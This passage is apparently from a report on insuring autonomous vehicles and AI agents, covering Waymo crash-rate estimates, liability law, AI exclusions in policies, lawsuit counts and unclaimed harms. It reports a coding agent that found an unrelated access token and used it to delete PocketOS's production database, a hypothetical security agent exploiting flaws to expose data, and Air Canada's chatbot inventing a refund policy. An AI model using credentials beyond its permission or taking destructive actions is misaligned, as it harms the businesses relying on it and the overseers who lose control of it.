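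The model's forecasts for new cities show how little an insurer can know in advance. It predicts 0.98 crashes per million miles in Denver, with a 95% range of 0.20 to 3.9, and 1.18 in Boston, with a range of 0.14 to 8.3. For Miami it predicts 0.68, and the top of the range is about 250 times the bottom.

Even the central estimates for Denver, Boston and Miami look wrong. All three are far below the 2.9 for Phoenix, the existing city with the lowest rate, and Boston's is a sixth of the rate in San Francisco, the city it most resembles. This is probably because the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the software factor, which is about 6 for the version label attached to 99% of the crashes. Including it gives roughly 6 for Denver, 7 for Boston and 4 for Miami, in line with the rates in cities where Waymo already drives. An insurer that filed the published figures would have charged about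 a sixth of what the model implies.

The paper acknowledges other limits. Federal crash reports are not claims, so an insurer would have to substitute its own records. The model predicts how often crashes happen but not what they cost. Its map data may also miss hazards particular to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Freeways and new software

Freeways are harder to price than a new city, because none of the 25.3 million miles were driven on them. One simple approach is to count each city mile as a fraction of a freeway mile. With the weak prior, and keeping the benchmark of 3 for simplicity, counting every mile in full gives 0.42 claims per million miles. Counting each as half a mile gives 0.49, and as a tenth of a mile gives 0.91. If city miles count for nothing, the estimate returns to 3. No data determine the fraction, so the underwriter has to choose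 it. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, a careful underwriter would choose a low one.

New software raises the same difficulty within a single city. Insurance Business' *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer* warns that last quarter's losses may be of limited relevance to the next version. Actuarial Review's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* notes that insurers may not know whether a car is running the current version. A large fleet can rebuild its record quickly. At 50 million miles a quarter, a new version would have a weight of 0.99 within three months under the weak prior, or 0.47 if k were 56 million miles. With k at 56 million, a fleet that drives a million miles a quarter would have a weight of only 0.02 after the same three months. AI agents present the same problem because their underlying models change every few months.

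### What insurers charge now

Drivers of ordinary cars can already buy insurance by the mile, usually for a monthly base rate plus a few cents per mile (NerdWallet, *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*). Lemonade, an American insurer, halves the per-mile charge for Tesla owners while the car's Full Self-Driving software is engaged. It reads the mileage directly from the car, so owners don't have to report it. In October 2026, Lemonade extended the product to Teslas with older hardware, which run a reduced version of the software (Lemonade, 2026).

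Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, and a person must watch the road throughout. The discount therefore reflects the risk of a human and a computer driving together, and Waymo's record is of little use in judging it.

Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's figures, which show 52% fewer crashes overall with the software engaged. This gives the manufacturer's estimate almost full credibility weight; at half weight, the discount would be 26%. The same figures show a reduction of 63% off the highway but only 14% on it, so a driver who uses the software mainly on highways gets a larger discount than Tesla's data support. Electrek reports criticism that Tesla's safety data give too much weight to highway driving and compare Tesla's cars with a much older national fleet. Drivers may also choose to use the software on easier stretches of road.

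In 2024, David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Reuters that insurance claims showed no reduction from partly automated driving systems (Claims Journal, *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*, 2024). Tesla has released new versions since, so the finding may no longer hold, but unlike Tesla's 52% figure, it came from claims. Lemonade may have better evidence than it publishes, since its co-founder Shai Wininger said that its models use detailed sensor data from the cars (Carrier Management, 2026).

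The discount on the whole bill is smaller than 50%. Suppose a driver pays $50 a month plus 6 cents a mile, drives 1,000 miles, and uses the software for half of them at half the per-mile rate. The bill falls from $110 to $95, or 14%. Tesla, which has the fullest data on its cars, offered up to 10% off through its own insurance arm in January 2026 to drivers who used the software for more than half their miles, according to Carrier Management.

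The Cybercab, a Tesla with no human driver, will test how well insurers can price a car without a loss record. Tesla plans the first deliveries for December 2026 and leaves owners to arrange their own insurance. *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reports that Roamly, a specialist insurer, announced a policy for the car in November. No private owner has yet made a claim, so Z is zero and the price has to come entirely from a benchmark that someone chose.

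Robotaxi companies buy cover for whole fleets. Waymo's September 2026 agreement with Allianz Partners includes motor fleet insurance, general liability, product liability (for harm caused by a defective product), claims handling and vehicle recovery. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that the work begins in Germany, where Waymo plans a commercial launch in Munich at the end of 2027. Allianz's technology centre will contribute crash analysis, and the two companies may publish joint research once they have operating data.

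Buying fleet and product cover from one insurer makes sense when the same company owns the car and operates the software. The insurer then has less reason to argue over which policy should pay, and it sees both kinds of loss. Allianz's exact terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives to Waymo's American record.

### Fewer claims, but how expensive?

All these calculations concern frequency. The price also depends on severity, and the record is much weaker there because two injury claims are too few to estimate the chance of a $5 million claim. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) counts 38 American states with rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, and the minimums run from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

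Large American jury awards make pricing even harder. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded $329 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, according to Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles* (2025). Spread over the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by June 2026, one award of that size would cost $1.22 a mile, against about 1.5 cents for human drivers' property damage claims. A fleet could cut its crashes by 90% and still be unprofitable to insure if courts made awards this large for the remaining ones. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), an underwriter similarly warned that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts.

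Insurers usually cap how much any single loss counts in a fleet's own record. This would keep one large claim from distorting the record, but the insurer would have to price losses above the cap using data from the wider market. That data comes mostly from lawsuits against human drivers and their employers. A jury may be angrier with a technology company than with a tired driver and award more, so a price based on those lawsuits could be too low.

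A robotaxi's cameras and other sensors are expensive to replace, but that matters less for its liability insurance than the vehicle's price suggests. When the robotaxi is at fault, its liability insurer pays for the other car. The sensors make liability claims more expensive when a human driver is at fault for hitting the robotaxi, and the human's insurer pays those claims.

### Why American insurers want more data

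The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) says its members write 48% of American motor insurance. In response to the IIHS crash study of July 2026, it said insurers still needed credible loss data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they could rate automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

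The objection about frequency is weak for Waymo's property damage claims on city streets. Only a very narrow prior can keep the estimate close to the human rate, and such a prior is inconsistent with the record. Chris Moore, who runs Apollo ibott, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, called Waymo's 2024 result "a staggering benchmark" in a comment that Waymo published. The objection is much stronger for other operators, for freeways and for severity.

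Causation is the hardest item on NAMIC's list because the evidence is usually in the car. NAMIC's analysis, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (Odom, 2025), cites an estimate that an autonomous vehicle produces up to four terabytes of data a day. The law is unclear on whether the owner, the manufacturer or the insurer may use that data. Underwriters traditionally rely on a driver's accidents and traffic offences. Without a driver, the closest equivalent is the software's history, which the manufacturer holds.

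NAMIC lobbies for insurers to have access to vehicle data, so it has an interest in this complaint. But the complaint matches what insurers of Tesla owners face. An insurer with a few thousand policies cannot build a credible record for each software version by itself, so it depends on the manufacturer's figures or on telemetry the manufacturer agrees to share.

### Who pays after a crash

The law on who pays also determines whose records contain the claim. Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that in most American states, a crash victim seeks compensation from a negligent driver and, if the vehicle malfunctioned, from the manufacturer under product liability law. The insurer that paid can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer through subrogation.

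The claims record is fairly complete when one company runs the whole fleet. A victim of a Waymo car claims against Waymo, whatever went wrong, so Swiss Re and Waymo could count claims per mile from one set of records. With privately owned cars, the same claims would be spread across dozens of insurers. If a Tesla owner has a crash with Full Self-Driving engaged, the owner's insurer may record it as an ordinary driving error. The insurer would need evidence of a software fault to shift the cost to Tesla, and for a $5,000 repair the investigation could easily cost more than the claim. Claims caused by small software errors could therefore stay in motor insurers' files and never appear in the manufacturer's loss record.

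Larger claims do reach manufacturers, but slowly. The Florida verdict came six years after the crash, and Tesla had replaced the software many times by then. If a state requires a human to supervise the car, Clyde & Co expects claims against both the supervisor and the manufacturer, which would split the claims from one crash between several policies.

*Liability and Safety*, by Matthias Trüstedt, a senior executive at Allianz, describes the German rules. The vehicle's owner is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and must carry insurance. The victim only has to show that the damage occurred while the vehicle was operating. The owner's insurer pays the victim and can then pursue the manufacturer or the software company. German lawmakers kept this system when they changed the law for automated vehicles in 2017 and 2021.

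Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim directly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The policy may exclude the policyholder's own injuries if they result from failing to install an update that the policyholder knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. British insurers therefore have a financial reason to record which software version a car was running, which American claims files often omit.

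Strict liability gives a more complete count of harm because a claim does not depend on proving a mistake. In Germany, a pedestrian hurt by a robotaxi that was not at fault can generally claim, though a court may reduce the payment if the pedestrian was careless. In much of the United States, the same pedestrian might get nothing, and the loss record would show no paid claim. Waymo's cars could therefore have a higher claim rate in Munich than in Phoenix even if they drove equally well. To use its American record in Munich, Allianz would have to adjust for differences in the law as well as in the streets.

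Under strict liability, an insurer can pay a claim without finding out why the crash happened. Trüstedt proposes that manufacturers, regulators and insurers jointly run a Europe-wide database of every accident in autonomous mode. This would help Allianz as well as smaller insurers that have to price driverless cars without any claims history of their own.

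## What loss records exist for AI agents today?

Insurers could price Waymo's cars from a short record because they could count both claims and miles. For AI agents, they have few claims labelled as AI claims and no agreed measure of use equivalent to the mile. Most losses that agents cause fall under policies with no terms about AI.

### Silent cover

Suppose a shop's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that the warranty covers a repair, and the customer loses $3,000 by relying on the answer. The customer claims against the shop, whose general liability and cyber policies neither name AI nor exclude it. Insurers call such cover silent and have usually not charged for it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under silent cover in March 2026. The figure can only be an informed guess, because insurers that have never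 asked their policyholders about agents do not know how much of the risk they hold.

Silent cover may not pay. Hill and Pocock, in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote with MIT and Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, argue that AI creates liabilities which standard policies may not recognise. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises the gaps they found:

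| Type of policy | What it usually covers | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Ransomware, data breaches and similar events, whether or not the attacker used AI | Injury, defamation, and financial loss from an AI system's false answers |
| Technology errors and omissions | Mistakes by firms that supply AI tools | Mistakes by firms that only use them |
| Product liability | Harm from physical devices that AI controls | Financial loss or discrimination caused by software alone |
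| General liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation | Generative AI, if the insurer has adopted the new exclusions |

On this reading, neither of the shop's policies would pay the $3,000. But the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing types of liability insurance already cover AI, and that worries about insuring it will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Testudo sells policies that fill gaps in coverage, so it gains when a report finds many of them. The disagreement is also partly about who the policyholder is. A law firm usually has professional liability cover, which pays for its mistakes whether a junior lawyer or a chatbot made them, but a shop usually doesn't.

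Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND read the policy wordings that American insurers file with state regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they found some insurers excluding AI, some covering it, and a larger group doing neither. They identified this last group by elimination. They think a policy that is silent on AI may still cover AI losses, but that a dispute is more likely.

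Insurers also keep poor records of claims under silent cover, because few of their databases have a field for AI. An interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* said that most insurers do not publicly label AI incidents separately, and that many quietly treat them as cyber, fraud or professional liability claims. If the shop's insurer did pay the $3,000, it would probably file the payment under ordinary customer complaints.

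A few specialist insurers have more information on AI losses. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters who insure lawyers against malpractice claims see losses rising as the profession adopts AI. The cyber insurer Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders to show where AI has driven up claims and where it has not. It lists attacks, deepfakes and lawsuits that people produce in bulk with AI, but not errors by a policyholder's own agent.

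### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes standard wordings that appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026 it gave insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists them:

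- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Both language-model agents and chatbots that only answer questions fit this definition. Trout and colleagues think it works for an exclusion, but would want a policy that covers AI to distinguish agents from chatbots. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects lawsuits over the scope of the exclusions because they apply to any harm "arising out of" generative AI. If an employee drafts an instruction manual with a chatbot, a colleague checks it, and a customer gets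 hurt while following it, the parties could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI.

General liability policies never covered most purely financial losses, so the ISO forms matter less for agents than headlines suggest. They would change little for a firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier. They would remove cover for a case like Wolf River Electric's. The Minnesota solar company is suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which it says cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. According to Hinton, the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for specialty policies, which applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, the content it generates, dealings with AI vendors, and even executives' statements about AI.

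It is hard to tell how many policies now contain such exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, and Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* names AIG and Great American among the insurers that sought permission. But approval only allows an insurer to use a form, and RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO forms. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost AI cover. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in raising the alarm.

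The exclusions will distort claims data as a measure of safety. If an insurer applies an AI exclusion, it closes the claim without paying, so counts of paid claims, such as Swiss Re and Waymo's, omit the harm. Paid claims involving AI could therefore fall in 2027 even if agents cause as much harm as before.

### Losses without a hacker

Most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in to a server or an employee taking data without permission. An agent can do the same damage with access that its owner gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent could exploit one of the flaws, move through the company's systems and expose sensitive data, with no hacker involved and possibly no unauthorised access at the outset.

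*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software, meaning the live databases the business runs on. A typical cyber policy would probably have paid for restoring the data and for lost business if a hacker had deleted them, but when an agent does it, the insurer may first ask whether the agent had permission to access them.

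MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers are reviewing their policy wordings, mostly to explain how existing terms apply to AI rather than to add exclusions. QBE says its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, but does not say what happens when there is no such incident. Some executives told Reuters (in a report carried by Claims Journal) that parts of the industry are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many organisations at once, according to Jenny Soubra of Verisk. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may class as a non-cyber event. A firm with such a loss would have to look for cover under another policy, and its general liability policy might contain the ISO exclusion.

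### Policies that name AI

Several firms now sell affirmative cover, meaning policies that explicitly name AI risks and include them in the premium. These policies pay out under different conditions, so they will produce different records.

Munich Re's aiSure began as something close to a guarantee. Risk & Insurance describes it as a performance warranty for AI developers and companies that use their own AI systems. If a vendor promises that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent invoices and it catches 90%, the warranty could cover the losses from the shortfall. Such a policy would produce data quickly, but much of it would be about disappointed customers, not injured third parties. Romanosky and Robinson describe Munich Re's cover more broadly, as including false answers, bias, privacy breaches and harmful content.

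Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, launched its cover in 2025. It insures against AI systems that underperform, produce false output or infringe intellectual property, and it requires continuing assessments of the model's quality. Testudo's policy, on sale since January 2026, is closest to ordinary liability insurance. It covers lawsuits that stem from a company's use of generative AI, such as copyright and discrimination claims, according to American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*. It is a claims-made policy, which means it covers claims made while it is in force. An insurer selling such policies knows its claim count soon after the year ends, whereas a policy tied to the date of the accident can produce claims for years afterwards.

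The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, designed its insurance for AI agents. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, gives the examples of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Auditors first test the agent against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, by trying to make it leak data or act dangerously, and the premium depends on how safe the agent proves to be.

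Other insurance that explicitly covers AI is narrower than it sounds. Coalition's 2024 addition to its cyber policies covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes, but not faulty AI output in general. AXA XL's addition covers risks to firms that build their own AI, such as poisoned training data.

Standalone AI policies now offer limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, who expect the largest deployments to need ten to a hundred times that much cover. Prices are mostly private. RAND found no standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where insurers file their policy wordings, and often their rates, with state regulators. Specialist insurers outside that market generally do not have to file either, so outsiders cannot infer from premiums how risky these insurers think agents are. No paid claim appears in Risk & Insurance's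 account of aiSure, Armilla and Testudo, but this is weak evidence about whether any has been paid, because insurers seldom publicise individual claims.

The first policyholders may also be unusual. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had serious incidents tended to be more interested in buying cover. If those firms buy first, early claims will overstate the risk of a typical deployer. Other firms may not buy until they have suffered a loss. More than 90% of the business leaders in the survey wanted AI cover, but the head of the broker CRC Specialty thinks it may take real losses to sell it, according to *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026). Insurers also need data on those losses to set a price.

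### What the lawsuit and incident counts contain

Without claims data, researchers have turned to public lists of lawsuits and incidents. Their totals vary widely:

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo | American lawsuits related to generative AI, 2020 to 2025 | More than 700 |
| The news site *The Information*, as Trout and colleagues cite it | AI lawsuits by American consumers in 2025 alone | About 800 |
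| Trout and colleagues | Lawsuits over generative or other advanced AI in George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation, filed 2023 to 2025 | 173 |
| Romanosky and Robinson | Generative AI lawsuits in the Database of AI Litigation | 249 |

The first two totals cannot describe the same thing. Gallagher Re's report says filings rose 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. If those rates refer to annual filings, about 350 of its 700 suits date from 2025, less than half of the 800 that *The Information* counted for that year. The growth rates nearly match, at 137% and 140%, so the two counts probably follow the same trend but use different inclusion rules. Such rules can change a total substantially. Trout and colleagues started with 415 entries, removed four duplicates, and searched the rest for terms such as "chatbot", "LLM" and the names of well-known models. This left 217 cases, of which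 173 fell within the three years they covered.

Most of these lawsuits do not concern anything an agent did. In Romanosky and Robinson's data, 150 of the 249 lawsuits allege that a developer infringed intellectual property or trained its model improperly. In Gallagher Re's count, the largest category that Risk & Insurance reports is patent infringement, at 11.9%, and a patent suit is not evidence that an AI system caused an accident. The sums can also mislead. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, the largest copyright settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). That payment alone would add $6 million to the average cost of a case across 249 lawsuits. It concerned books that the company had used for training, and it would have been owed even if nobody had ever used the model.

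Incident lists have a different bias. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit or that the media report. Romanosky and Robinson found 713 generative AI incidents in it, and 599 of them involved misinformation or deepfakes. A criminal who clones a voice to defraud a bank has caused harm with AI, but an insurer can't use that fraud loss to estimate how often the bank's own agent makes mistakes.

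Removing these categories leaves 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents that could involve agents. Many of those will involve something else, such as defamation by a chatbot or wrongful death suits from families who say a chatbot encouraged a suicide. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that deployers "barely register" in the data so far. Published court opinions are no better as a source. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American federal court opinions, found generative AI in only about 13% of the opinions relevant to AI, and a mismatch between the harms people document and those they litigate.

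The absence of deployers is odd, because the law tends to hold them responsible. Gallagher Re reports that courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool of whoever uses it, and that vendors' contracts typically cap their liability at twelve months of fees. If a shop pays $500 a month for its agent and the agent causes a $50,000 loss, the shop's insurer could usually recover no more than $6,000 from the vendor. Deployers' insurers should therefore bear most of the cost of agents' mistakes. Yet there are very few commonly cited cases, such as Air Canada's chatbot, the Replit agent and now PocketOS, and of these three only Air Canada's clearly ended as a liability claim.

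### Claims per what?

Calculating how often agents cause losses requires dividing the number of losses by exposure, so even a complete list of losses would not be enough. Insurers usually measure a company's exposure by its revenue or number of employees. Trout and colleagues point out that both are crude measures for agents, since a firm that occasionally summarises documents and a firm that runs many customer-service agents can have the same revenue. They recommend measuring usage directly, for example by the number of requests to the model or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Model providers already have these figures for every business customer.

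Tokens are easy to count, but claims per token is a poor measure of risk. Suppose two agents each process a million invoices and each cause five claims. One uses 2,000 tokens per invoice, and the other uses 20,000 because it reasons at length before acting. The second has a tenth as many claims per token, though both are equally safe per invoice. A company could improve its apparent record by switching to a model that uses more tokens for the same work.

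Counting tasks avoids that problem, but agents' tasks, unlike miles driven, are getting longer, by about eightfold a year at the pace that Trout and colleagues estimate. If the tasks that people assign grew as quickly, the claim rate per task could rise eightfold in a year without agents becoming more dangerous per hour of work. Money moved is a sensible unit for an agent that pays suppliers, but not for one that writes code. Different kinds of agent probably need different units, as homes and vans do, and an insurer would then have few claims from which to calculate each rate.

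Waymo's claims could also be compared with those of human drivers. An agent that pays invoices has no such benchmark, because few firms record how many claims their clerks' mistakes cause per thousand invoices. Suppose they did, and clerks caused five claims per million invoices. If an agent handled 600,000 invoices without a claim, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its claim rate equal to the clerks' rate. A busy agent could handle that many invoices in weeks, though the insurer would still have to wait for late claims.

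Professional liability insurance may offer a way round this. Insurers of law firms already know how many lawyers and malpractice claims each firm has. If they also recorded which firms use agents, and for what, they could compare claims per lawyer at firms with and without agents, without counting tokens. Firms that adopt agents early may differ from the rest in size, specialism or carefulness, so the insurers would have to adjust for that, as Swiss Re and Waymo's researchers did for postcodes.

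### AIUC's incident-to-usage index

AIUC has made the most direct attempt to calculate an incident rate. Trout and colleagues wanted an equivalent of deaths per mile driven, so they built an incident index and a usage index from public data for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which include reports of illegal content and, for Anthropic, banned accounts. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed, and company spending on model access, which has double weight. The researchers scaled each series to its 2023 value where they had one.

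Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold, or roughly 100% a year, while usage grew 19.3-fold, or roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%.

The researchers then removed each series in turn to see whether the result depended on any single one. The ratio for 2025 stayed between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they removed two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left only the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic in the incident index, and Trout and colleagues attribute the sharp rise there partly to missing data for 2023.

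These checks show that the fall does not depend on one series, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they cannot show that the series measure safety. The researchers have three yearly data points, too few to establish a trend. Their incidents include attempts that companies blocked and allegations in court as well as harms that happened, and most of the usage they count is consumer chat, although the report is about agents in businesses. They also suspect that reporting has fallen behind as AI has become routine. If journalists stop covering chatbot errors because the errors are no longer news, the ratio falls even if the chatbots have not improved.

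One comparison in their appendix is more consistent because it uses OpenAI data for both incidents and usage. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's content reports and moderation actions grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The ratio of reports and actions to messages therefore fell by only about 12%, whereas the main index fell by an average of about 56% a year. OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide some real progress. But much of the fall in the main index clearly comes from pairing incidents from one source with usage from another, particularly corporate spending on models, which grew 25-fold.

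AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and a finding that AI is becoming safer per use helps persuade insurers and customers that the risk is insurable. But AIUC also published the finding's weaknesses, and it would lose money if it priced its policies on an overly favourable number. The index is best read as a sign that reported incidents have grown more slowly than usage. It is not a claim rate, and underwriters could not use it to calculate a pure premium.

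That formula also includes the severity of losses. If incidents per unit of usage really fell by 80%, an average loss five times larger would cancel the gain. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing, from the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The public databases can't show whether the average loss has grown too, because they rarely if ever record what an incident cost.

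## Which harms caused by AI agents never become claims?

An agent with no claims against it may be safe, or the people it harmed may never have filed claims. For a harm to reach an insurer's records, someone has to notice it and trace it to the agent. The law has to allow a claim, no contract can rule it out, and it has to be worth pursuing. The responsible firm needs insurance that covers the loss, the loss has to exceed the deductible, and the insurer has to record that an agent caused it.

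The shares of harms that get through each step multiply. If four in five harms got through each of these eight steps, about 17% would reach the record, but if only half got through each step, 0.4% would.

### How a harm drops out

A passenger won a claim over an answer from Air Canada's chatbot, but the claim could easily never have been made. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount, but staff said the airline did not give it after travel. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars, made up of 651 in compensation and the rest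 in interest and fees.

Moffatt noticed the error because the chatbot had promised too much and the airline refused to honour the promise. If the chatbot had wrongly said that Air Canada had no bereavement fares, Moffatt would probably have paid full price and never found out. Errors that deny people something are much harder to spot than errors that offer them something. Webber and Newkirk (2026) point out in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent checking. People use agents largely to avoid doing that checking. If an AI tax agent overlooks a $300 deduction, the client receives a return that looks correct and a slightly smaller refund, with nothing to compare them with.

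People who notice a loss may still be unable to trace it to an agent. A rejected rental applicant, for example, may not know whether an agent misread a payslip or a clerk preferred someone else. Companies can have the same difficulty. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, writes in Tufts Now that it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyberattack.

Sometimes the victim has nobody to claim against. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading agent sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and that users are responsible for such mistakes. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, also bore the first loss when an agent it was using deleted its database. According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to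 delete the storage volume that held the data. A liability claim could arise if PocketOS's customers lost money and demanded it back.

Some harms also go unclaimed because claiming isn't worth the effort. Moffatt claimed $880 without a lawyer, paid $125 in fees, and waited fifteen months after the flights for a decision. Hardly anyone would do that for $8. If a shopping agent cost 100,000 customers $8 each by choosing slightly more expensive products, the total harm would be $800,000, possibly without a single claim. Legal uncertainty further discourages claims. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the protection for buyers whose agents make mistakes as "murky".

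Contracts can block claims that the law would otherwise allow. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings from other big American banks. Many American consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions, in which many customers sue together. An insurer would still record a demand for arbitration as a claim, but without a class action, the 100,000 customers who each lost $8 have no practical way to recover the money.

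If the responsible firm has no insurance, insurers have no record of any payment it makes. An insured firm's policy may contain one of the AI exclusions that insurers introduced in 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a business may also give up a claim it was entitled to make because it assumes its policy does not cover an AI loss. For example, a shop that has read about the exclusions might pay a customer's $3,000 warranty loss itself, even though its own policy had never changed.

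Deductibles keep most of the remaining small claims out of insurers' data. The best-known claim over a chatbot's mistake, a claim of 812 dollars against a large airline, is probably missing from that data because the airline's liability policy is unlikely to cover so small an amount.

Few claims databases have a field for AI, so an insurer may record a paid claim under another cause. If a law firm's agent cites a court case that does not exist and the client loses a motion, the adjuster will probably record the cause as "research error".

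### What happened when researchers checked hospital records

Nobody has measured how many of the harms caused by AI agents become claims. The best-measured comparison comes from American hospitals, where researchers looked for injuries in patients' medical records and then checked which patients had filed claims.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often negligent injuries led to malpractice claims in New York State. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in 1984 with statewide malpractice claims. Reviewers of the medical records had identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, and eight of them had filed claims. The researchers estimated the statewide share at 1.5% after weighting the sample.

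New York has many lawyers and a lot of malpractice litigation, so the result might not have applied elsewhere. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the study in two states with far fewer claims. Nurses screened 14,700 hospital records from 1992 for possible injuries. Doctors then judged whether it was more likely than not that medical treatment had caused an injury, and whether it was more likely than not that the treatment had been negligent. The researchers compared the patients' names, birth dates, social security numbers and hospital dates with claims filed up to the end of 1996. The insurers that supplied the claims wrote about 80% of malpractice policies in Utah and 90% in Colorado.

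| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients injured by negligence | 280 | 161 |
| Of these, patients who claimed | 8 | 4 |
| Share who claimed | 1.5% (weighted) | 2.5% |
| All claims found for the sampled patients | 51 | 18 |

Serious injuries were hardly more likely to lead to a claim. In Utah and Colorado, about 3.8% of the negligent injuries that caused significant or major disability led to one.

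Most of the claims came from patients in whose records the reviewers saw no negligence. In Utah and Colorado, the reviewers found no negligence in 14 of the 18 claims, and no injury from treatment at all in ten of those 14. Statewide totals therefore overstate how often victims of negligence claim. In New York, matched records show that about one victim in 65 claimed. Localio and colleagues' statewide estimate of 7.6 negligent injuries for every malpractice claim would suggest about one in eight, but most of those claims came from other patients.

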